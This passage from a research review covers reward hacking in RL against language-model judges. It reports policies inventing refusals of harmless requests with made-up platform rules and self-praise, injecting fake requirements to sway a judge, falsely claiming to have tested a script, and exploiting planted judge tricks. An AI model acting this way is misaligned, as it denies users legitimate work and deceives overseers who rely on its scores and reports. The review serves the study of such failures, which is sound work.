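A second trick, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.5% of the time, has an exposure of about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rate the second trick as more dangerous, but the policy would receive five times as many rewards for the first.

Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first trick they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, the highest propensity in 2, and neither in 5.

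Exposure also predicted when a trick would take off. Doubling a trick's exposure roughly halved the time it took, as expected if a trick takes off after a fixed number of rewards. According to the fitted line, the onset step is roughly 280 divided by the exposure. The trick with an exposure of 6.1 should therefore take off near step 45, and the one with 1.2 near step 240, by which time the first would probably have crowded it out. In the main runs, no policy exploited a trick whose exposure was below 1.92.

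For deciding which tricks are at risk at all, the false-positive rate does almost as well. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure ranked an exploited trick above an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the original four judges, where guessing would give 50%. Exposure did so 97.4% of the time, the false-positive rate 93.7% and propensity 84.7%. The judge's static accuracy managed 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. (It had a handicap, because it is the same for every trick that a judge sees.)

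The 12 runs start from only three seeded policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Trick strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would leave in by accident.

### Two tricks at a time

To address this, Lyu and colleagues planted only two tricks in each of six new policies, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would find one trick first and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows averages over two runs for each pair. The "claim of proof" is a string stating that the answer is correct and that theorems could prove it.

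| Judge | Trick | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.4 | Yes |
| | Claim of proof | 0.5% | 90% | 1.1 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.4 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6% | 86% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof | 1.5% | 90% | 3.4 | Yes |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.5 | No |

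The trick with the higher exposure won all six runs. Against the same judge, the claim of proof lost when the policy rarely wrote it and won when the policy wrote it three times as often. This is the clearest evidence that what the policy tends to write matters as well as the judge's flaws. The timing predictions were less accurate, as every trick took off between steps 40 and 60, earlier than the predicted 59 to 84 but within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded.

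They also tested what happens when a developer patches one flaw. In four repeated runs, a program rejected one trick regardless of the judge's verdict. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the program blocked the trick that had won the original run, the policy switched to another, and the patch delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps. A developer who patches each exploit after finding it may therefore gain very little time.

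The failed prediction concerned a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so writing the fake message earned hardly more reward than answering normally.

### Why policies exploited judges only on hard problems

The policy did not exploit the judge in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, even when a trick's exposure was as high as 9.4. It exploited the judge in 7 of the 12 matching runs, which differed only in using hard problems.

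The advantage formula explains most of this. Let $q$ be the share of a group of eight responses that the judge accepts. With the sample standard deviation that Lyu and colleagues use, the earlier shortcut becomes:

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}} \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{7q}{8(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones. The bottom row of the table below shows the average advantage of a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time.

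| | Hard problems, $q = 0.20$ | Easy problems, $q = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Rejected response | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Trick with a 60% acceptance rate | 0.94 | −0.10 |

An accepted trick earns about 2.7 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues, who measured the ratio at about 2.6, emphasize this difference most, but the penalty for a rejected trick also matters. On easy problems, this trick does slightly worse than a normal answer, so GRPO discourages it. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time would still gain on easy problems, but only about 30% as much as on hard ones.

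Lyu and colleagues tried a score that includes the penalty. It ranked exploited tricks above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, mainly because it gave lower scores to tricks on easy problems.

The hard and easy sets drew on two maths collections in different proportions, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that changed. However, a coding study without a language-model judge points to the same conclusion. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on programming problems whose automatic tests they could cheat. Policies started cheating earlier when the problems ran from easy to hard, a common choice, than they did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheats.

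### One trick replacing another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In three of the four two-trick runs where the first trick to spread had the lower false-positive rate, the other trick began spreading rapidly 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

A trick spreads when it is accepted more often than the average response in its group. At first most responses are honest attempts, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepts about a fifth of them. Both "{" and "Thought process:" do far better than that, but the policy writes "{" more often, so "{" spreads first. Once "{" fills most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches the 69% rate for "{", and writing it brings no further advantage. "Thought process:", which is accepted 86% of the time, still beats the average and begins to spread.

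The other trick can take over only if the policy still uses it occasionally. In the fourth run, the claim of proof disappeared from the outputs before it could take over, and the claim of authority lasted until the end.

Lyu and colleagues saw six later exploits across all their experiments, each with a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. A developer who wants to predict where a long run will end up should therefore look at the judge's flaws with the highest false-positive rates, even those with low exposure. The final outputs are also a poor guide to how the hacking began, since the first trick may have disappeared by then.

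### The fine-tuned judge and its newer rivals

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against the two small judges from Huang and colleagues' runs, an answer checker and the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3% for the original.

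The exposure measurements are consistent with this result. The original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 in only one run, the one in which the policy exploited that judge. But the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two judges also had different prompts, which Lyu and colleagues kept.

Their audit shows how much judges differ on the two best-known tricks:

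| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge, 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| The model it was made from | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts almost nothing except "{", so averaging over all 14 strings would make it look like a robust judge. At the middle dose, a policy that writes "{" in 1.2% of its responses would have an exposure of about 2.6, enough for exploitation in most runs. For the policy with the lowest dose of "{", Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted in advance that nothing would happen.

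Lyu and colleagues did not train against Qwen3.8-27B because its highest exposure was below 0.17. That is a good result, but they tested only 14 fixed strings, and a policy in training might find a different exploit.

The prompt may also matter. The same Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" only 24% of the time with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and on different problems.

### Biases added to a rubric judge

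A trick string is easy to recognise, but the habits that policies learn under rubrics, such as flattery or self-praise, blend into real answers. Wang and colleagues, who defined reward hacking as growth in a judge's bias term, built an environment called CHERRL to study these habits one at a time. They left the policy alone and planted the flaw in the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

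One judge uses the rubric to give the clean score, between 0 and 1. A second sets $b$ to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. Because the program logs the two parts separately, Wang and colleagues can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus instead of improving.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and the medical conversations of HealthBench. The bonus rewarded particular words or phrases, a friendly tone, a fixed three-part structure, or self-praise. Each of the eight settings paired one dataset with one of these features. Onset is the training step at which the full reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the feature was common in the highest-scoring responses.

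| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly tone | never | – |
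| HealthBench | Three-part structure | never | – |

The *odds ratio* measures whether the feature tended to appear in good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the policy praises itself in 20% of its good responses and 32% of the others, the odds are 0.25 (20 to 80) and 0.47 (32 to 68), so the ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

Wang and colleagues argue that features with a higher odds ratio emerge sooner, because GRPO reinforces everything in a good response. A friendly closing line, for example, becomes more common because it is reinforced along with the good advice above it. Self-praise appears more often in weak answers, so training towards better answers suppresses it until the bonus for self-praise outweighs that effect.

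The correlation in the table is strong, but it rests on only six points and could just about have arisen by chance. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but their figures are less supportive. At both strengths, the phrase bonus on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the structure bonus on VerInstruct, yet the policy exploited it much earlier. At 0.3, the phrase bonus had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, compared with 0.88 and step 316 for the structure bonus.

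How often the policy writes the feature at the start of training could explain some of the differences. Wang and colleagues suggest this for the two settings without hacking, since friendly closings are rare in instruction following and rigid structures are rare in medical advice. This explanation would also fit Lyu and colleagues' results. In CHERRL, the judge is meant to reward every response with the feature, so a feature's exposure should depend mostly on how often the policy writes it.

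How fast a feature spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. Most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the three-part structure spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it succeeded only 66% of the time with the structure and at least 95% of the time with the others. The structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses under all three bonuses, so a larger bonus didn't speed up its spread.

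Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most damage. Training on HealthBench with only the clean score raised the policy's benchmark result from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the result was 36.1, compared with 43.2 with the bonus for tone and 44.4 with the bonus for phrases. Self-praise was also the most harmful feature on VerInstruct.

CHERRL's artificial bias adds half the scale to every answer that contains self-praise, whereas a real judge might add only a little, and only to some answers. A smaller bonus delayed the onset of reward hacking, so the step numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts for a real judge.

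### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking began in their runs, so they tested whether a language-model agent could find that point from the logs alone. The agent could run calculations and read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores at each step, but it could not see the clean scores or the bonus. When it succeeded, it compared early and late responses, guessed at a habit the policy had picked up, counted how often that habit appeared across the run, and then searched more closely around the point where the count began to rise.

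The agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of which came from the slow-spreading structure. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps in total when running on the same model. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps separately found no hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a polite closing line looks harmless until a reader notices that every response has one.

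This costs about five cents a run, which is cheap compared with a panel of leading models. But every run in the test contained hacking and had only one planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking, or whether it could distinguish several habits that develop together.

### Trigger words that stalled or destroyed learning

Finding a flaw doesn't always ruin a policy. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted a different kind of error to see what determines how much damage a flaw does. Their policies added and subtracted decimal numbers, and a rule, not a language-model judge, checked the answers. The planted error was that the rule also accepted any response that contained a chosen word.

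The table gives accuracy on new problems after training, for two policies from different developers.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with the word and then solve the problem as before. Once almost every response contained it, all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. This trigger changed the policy's whole way of answering, and the resulting answers were nearly always wrong.

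A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than one that accepted a single word. The results were similar across three random seeds. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter policy, which is much larger than most policies in this field.

They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they calculated a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would receive from a perfect checker. It is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct answers, so it is close in spirit to the odds ratio in CHERRL. Four of the phrases illustrate the range:

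| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompany correct work led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare. Common phrases that accompany poor work led to collapse. The policy copied its own instructions over and over to earn its reward for "reason step by". Rare phrases that accompany poor work mostly disappeared, and the policy learned arithmetic almost normally.

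Exposure doesn't easily explain that last result. If 5.9% of 256 responses contain "let me verify" and most of them are wrong, the checker rewards about a dozen wrong responses a step. In Lyu and colleagues' maths runs, an exposure of 1.92 could be enough. Egashira and colleagues explain that a perfect checker would not reinforce the phrase, but their faulty checker rewarded it every time. Perhaps correct answers spread faster than the phrase because this task is much easier to learn than the hard maths problems. Whatever the reason, the 1.92 threshold doesn't carry over to other tasks.

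Two variations suggest that propensity and acceptance rate both matter. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally without discovering the fault. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it. At 80%, learning was slow but did not collapse completely.

Occasionally using a perfect checker helped, though how often it was needed depended on the flaw. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn the plateaus into slower but mostly successful learning. Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse with "python". In most cases the policy kept using the trigger word but also learned to do the work correctly.

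### Flaws that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in four runs without the planted strings. Three were against the most vulnerable of their original four judges. In the fourth, against the fine-tuned judge, the policy wrote a trick 5 times in 76,800 responses. The base policy's natural rate was 19 in 174,760, at which even a judge that accepted every trick would have rewarded one about once every 36 steps.

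The planted strings were therefore necessary at this scale, but policies in other experiments have collapsed without them. Zhao and colleagues' policy found "Thought process:" on its own, and Huang and colleagues' policy found the bracket. Scale could explain part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues' policy generated 8,192 responses per iteration, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' policy did per step, which gave a rare trick many more chances to appear.

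Fine-tuning data can also teach a model to cheat by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. They cheated by overwriting a program's tests, so the experiment involved no judge, but the share of bad examples was lower than in any of Lyu and colleagues' two-trick runs.

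Models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and reported that reinforcement learning produced less cheating than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models don't easily generalize cheating from one problem to another. In its fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. Lyu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained only Qwen policies, so their results might understate the risk for other models.

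To use exposure on an ordinary policy, a developer would have to measure very small propensities. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from each seeded policy. That is enough to find a trick that appears in 1% of responses, but probably not one that appears in 1 in 10,000. They also knew which 14 tricks to look for. *Importance sampling* can help with rare events. It draws responses from a source that produces exploits often, then weights each one by how likely the real policy was to write it. EleutherAI tried this on its coding problems, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

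Even a good estimate of propensity wouldn't predict when cheating becomes common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 coding runs and found that a policy that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its responses were cheats. The number of responses per problem, the learning rate and the order of the problems all changed the timing. Repeated runs with identical settings also varied so much that the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, was off by only 11%. Exposure is more reliable for ranking several tricks within one run, because they all share the same problems, settings and random variation.

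## Invented refusals that won high scores from stronger judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that refused harmless requests, cited a rule it had made up and then praised its own refusal. This trick worked on both the training judge and a stronger model. Researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit a flaw they planted in the reward, but in ordinary open-ended training they usually have to compare the training judge with a stronger model, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. That comparison fails if the same trick works on both.

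### One model as teacher and examiner

The team, from Meta and Yale University, wanted to know whether a judge provides a better training reward if it reasons in writing before scoring. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the gold evaluator throughout. At its highest reasoning setting, it read about 164,000 pairs of requests and answers and scored each answer from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores.

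The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is a form of distillation. Liu and colleagues then trained these judges further with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold evaluator's score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's. A judge that gives a 6 where the gold evaluator gave a 9 earns 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

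Liu and colleagues then used each judge's scores as the reward to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on requests the judges had not seen. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 60% of its probability on 9 and 40% on 8 gave a reward of 8.6. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

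This design makes the comparison between judges fair, because they all learned from the same model and had the same target. But it also means that the main experiment measures quality only by GPT-OSS-120B's scores.

### Judges that gave only a score

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The gold evaluator's scores peaked and then fell for every policy and judge size Liu and colleagues used. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

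Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size on maths problems, where an answer key can reveal the hacking. The judges saw no key and answered yes or no without reasoning. Wang measured how much of a judge's remaining resistance the policy wore away:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. An $h$ of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. With a half-billion-parameter policy, $h$ settled at 0.98 against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 against a 3-billion one and 0.37 against a 7-billion one. But judge size did not predict $h$ well across model families. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.67, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion reached 0.85.

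Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with their 14-billion-parameter judge. They added a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, but the gold score still collapsed similarly each time. They also had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for every request and gave the rubrics to the judge during both its own training and the policies' training. The rubrics improved the judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on ordinary answers, but the policies still hacked the judge.

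### Judges that reasoned before scoring

Training seemed to work with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The policies again approached the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the gold evaluator's scores rose too. Those scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A 300-step run, like those in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, would have ended long before this change.

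In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked the Llama policy for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it to write any text. It added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, followed by a note approving of the refusal. It then wrote out the supposed platform policy, which prohibited essays, personal development plans and, specifically, texts of 350 words. It ended by repeating that the request broke the rules and that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

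No gold evaluator is needed to see that this is a bad answer. The user asked for something harmless and got nothing.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the invented refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the essay was disallowed, and credited the policy with a proper refusal that offered alternatives. Its grading instructions were to look for text crafted to win a high score, but it wrote, "There's no adversarial content."

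The trick probably works because refusing is sometimes right. A judge that rewards harmlessness should give a high score to a refusal of a dangerous request, and it can depend on the text it is given for the rules about which requests are allowed. The policy supplied both the refusal and the rule that justified it. The self-praise resembles what developers had seen in their own training runs, but here it comes after the apparent end of the answer, where a judge may mistake it for part of the grading material. Text that a model mistakes for instructions or context is called *prompt injection*.

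It is less clear how the policy learned to do this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refuses some harmful requests, so training could have extended its refusals to harmless ones. The invented rules and the self-assessment may have become common separately but worked fully only in combination, which would explain the sudden rise in the gold score. Liu and colleagues say only that the policies probably needed enough exploration to find an effective strategy.

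The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still failed to detect the refusal trick after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The original prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and it warned about adversarial text because they had seen such outputs in preliminary runs. They changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the trick specifically, and put rules in the system message, which the judge had learned to treat as more authoritative than other text. They give no acceptance rates for the rewritten prompts, so some versions may have helped a little.

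### Success on a different benchmark

If the trick fooled only GPT-OSS-120B, the problem might not extend to many other experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 harder ones, mostly about programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged each answer by comparing it with one from a fixed baseline model rather than scoring it.

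They also trained a second Llama policy with a *pairwise* judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that reasons before choosing the better of two answers. The judge compared all 28 pairs among the eight answers to a request, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores answers one at a time.

The table gives win rates against the baseline, adjusted for length and formatting. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the harder requests.

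| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The last row shows a much larger model built on Llama 3.1, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama would not be expected to score near the top. Without the adjustment, the pairwise policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of its comparisons, ahead of every other model.

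The pairwise policy used a different trick. It answered the request, then wrote a new version of the request with extra requirements that its answer already met. When one user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot of a video every ten seconds, the policy wrote a script and added an invented instruction that required two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. GPT-4.1 listed these requirements as the user's own and marked down o3-mini's normal answer for not meeting them.

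The same output includes a claim that the script had been tested on a Mac. The policy can only write text, so it could not have run the script, and this is a clear case of a judge-trained policy faking verification. The script also calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it loads, doesn't appear to have.

On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer before judging, which is close to the remedy that worked for Chenyu Zhou on grade-school maths. Here, GPT-4.1's answer copied the policy's script and headings. A judge that has already read the candidate answers can copy from them instead of writing its own. The instruction may still have helped against the refusals, since the policy that refuses did far better on creative writing, where the judge's prompt doesn't include it. However, the requests and the baseline were also different there.

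The two Qwen policies did not score this high on Arena-Hard-V2, although the gold evaluator's scores for them had also risen. Liu and colleagues suspect a difference between the base models. They don't describe what the Qwen policies wrote, so it is unclear whether those policies also invented refusals and GPT-4.1 scored them lower, or whether the policies learned something that raises scores only from GPT-OSS-120B. It is also unclear how often training would find either trick, because the paper reports no repeated runs and only one successful policy per type of judge. Both evaluators date from 2025, and a newer one might reject these outputs.

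### What a gap between judges can miss

In the runs with non-reasoning judges, a gap opened between the training judge's scores and the gold evaluator's, which exposed the hacking. A developer could have gone back to the checkpoint where the gold score peaked.

With each score split into true quality $q$ and bias $b$ as before, and noise ignored, the gap between the two evaluators is

$$(q + b_{\text{training}}) - (q + b_{\text{gold}}) = b_{\text{training}} - b_{\text{gold}}$$

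The gap between the training judge's score and the gold evaluator's score does not depend on the answer's true quality. Suppose a helpful answer deserves a 7 and gets an 8 from the training judge and a 7 from the gold evaluator, a gap of one point. A baseless refusal deserves a 0 but gets a 9 from both, so there is no gap, and the refusal looks better by this test. A developer who chose a checkpoint by gold score would also keep the last one, where the refusals were most polished.

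How much reassurance a small gap offers depends on how often the two evaluators make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a preference benchmark. Each model picked the right answer 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong with probability

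$$0.08 + 0.56 \times 0.92 \approx 0.60$$

With independent errors, it would be 0.08. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Using a judge from another company may not solve this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both OpenAI models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which may partly explain why the refusals transferred. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Capability seems to matter at least as much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve, and in Hossain and colleagues' data the correlation between a leading model and a small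 open one was only 0.07.

A much weaker second evaluator might therefore catch some errors that several strong ones share, though it would add many of its own. All these correlations come from ordinary answers, and evaluators' errors could overlap more or less on the outputs that a policy finds in training.

This particular exploit could have been detected more easily by counting refusals of plainly harmless requests, which requires no judgment of quality. Reading a dozen outputs was also enough, and is how Liu and colleagues found it.

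### Did the judges inherit the gold evaluator's blind spots?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge becomes more effective when it learns from the reasoning of the gold evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B. "Effective" here means that the resulting policies score well with the gold evaluator, and the policy they examined did so by deceiving it. An alternative reading is that a judge trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so that a policy that learns to fool the judge also fools the gold evaluator.

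To find out how much the imitation mattered, Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges with GRPO alone, using the gold evaluator's scores without its reasoning. They trained others to imitate the shorter reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B produces at its low and medium settings. They measured agreement with the gold evaluator using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

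| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
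| 4B, reasoning | Scores and high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges are the most informative pair. Both reasoned before scoring and agreed with the gold evaluator almost equally well, but only the one that had imitated the evaluator's reasoning led to rising gold scores. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet it led to falling gold scores.

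This is what would happen if the judges had inherited blind spots from their teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained against the GRPO-only judges also found ways to earn high scores from their own judge, but the same methods didn't work on GPT-OSS-120B. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) makes inherited blind spots plausible. It found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced more stereotypes than ordinary instruction-tuned models and refused too many benign requests, and it warns that distillation can pass on a teacher's biases. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the teacher's reasoning, which can contain hallucinated content. A judge trained on such reasoning could have learned to treat rules as real because an answer mentions them.

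The results don't settle the matter, because a second explanation predicts nearly the same thing. Imitating long reasoning may have made the judges harder to fool with simple tricks. The policy would then have needed a better trick, and better tricks may work on most judges. GPT-4.1's verdicts favour this explanation, since GPT-4.1 taught none of the judges, although its shared developer weakens the point. Wang found a hint of the same effect without any distillation. Wrong answers that policies had learned to write against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge too, while those learned against the 1.5-billion one hardly did. (Some of the answers from the 7-billion runs were correct ones that the scoring program had misread.)

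Imitating a teacher's reasoning also wasn't sufficient by itself. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a higher peak in the gold score than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the score still declined afterwards. Perhaps a model that small can't reproduce its teacher's reasoning closely enough. The low-effort judge's reasoning averaged 43 tokens, compared with 982 for the high-effort one, so it had much less reasoning to copy.

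A direct test would be to distil equally accurate judges from two teachers made by different developers, train a policy against each judge, and have both teachers score each policy's outputs. If judges inherit their teachers' blind spots, each policy should get much more inflated scores from its own judge's teacher than from the other teacher.

### Which judge wins may depend on who measures

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of creative writing, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Its gold evaluator, which gives its verdict without reasoning, was a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which one had received more votes. The evaluator then labelled story pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others answered at once.

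At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on a fixed set of stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train policies with an online form of DPO, those trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak Elo rating in 7 of 8 matched settings. The average advantage was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

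The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them any of the gold evaluator's reasoning. The reasoning judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment were trained the same way. In both studies, the policies that the gold evaluator scored highest were trained against judges that had learned to reach verdicts the way it did. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, which they did not test, that their answer-only judges share preferences with the gold evaluator that people may not have.

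Two of their checks suggest caution about the higher ratings. A different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the best outputs from both kinds of training and preferred those from training with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line. The gold evaluator was given only one or two stories at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition.

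### True answers and a hostile critic

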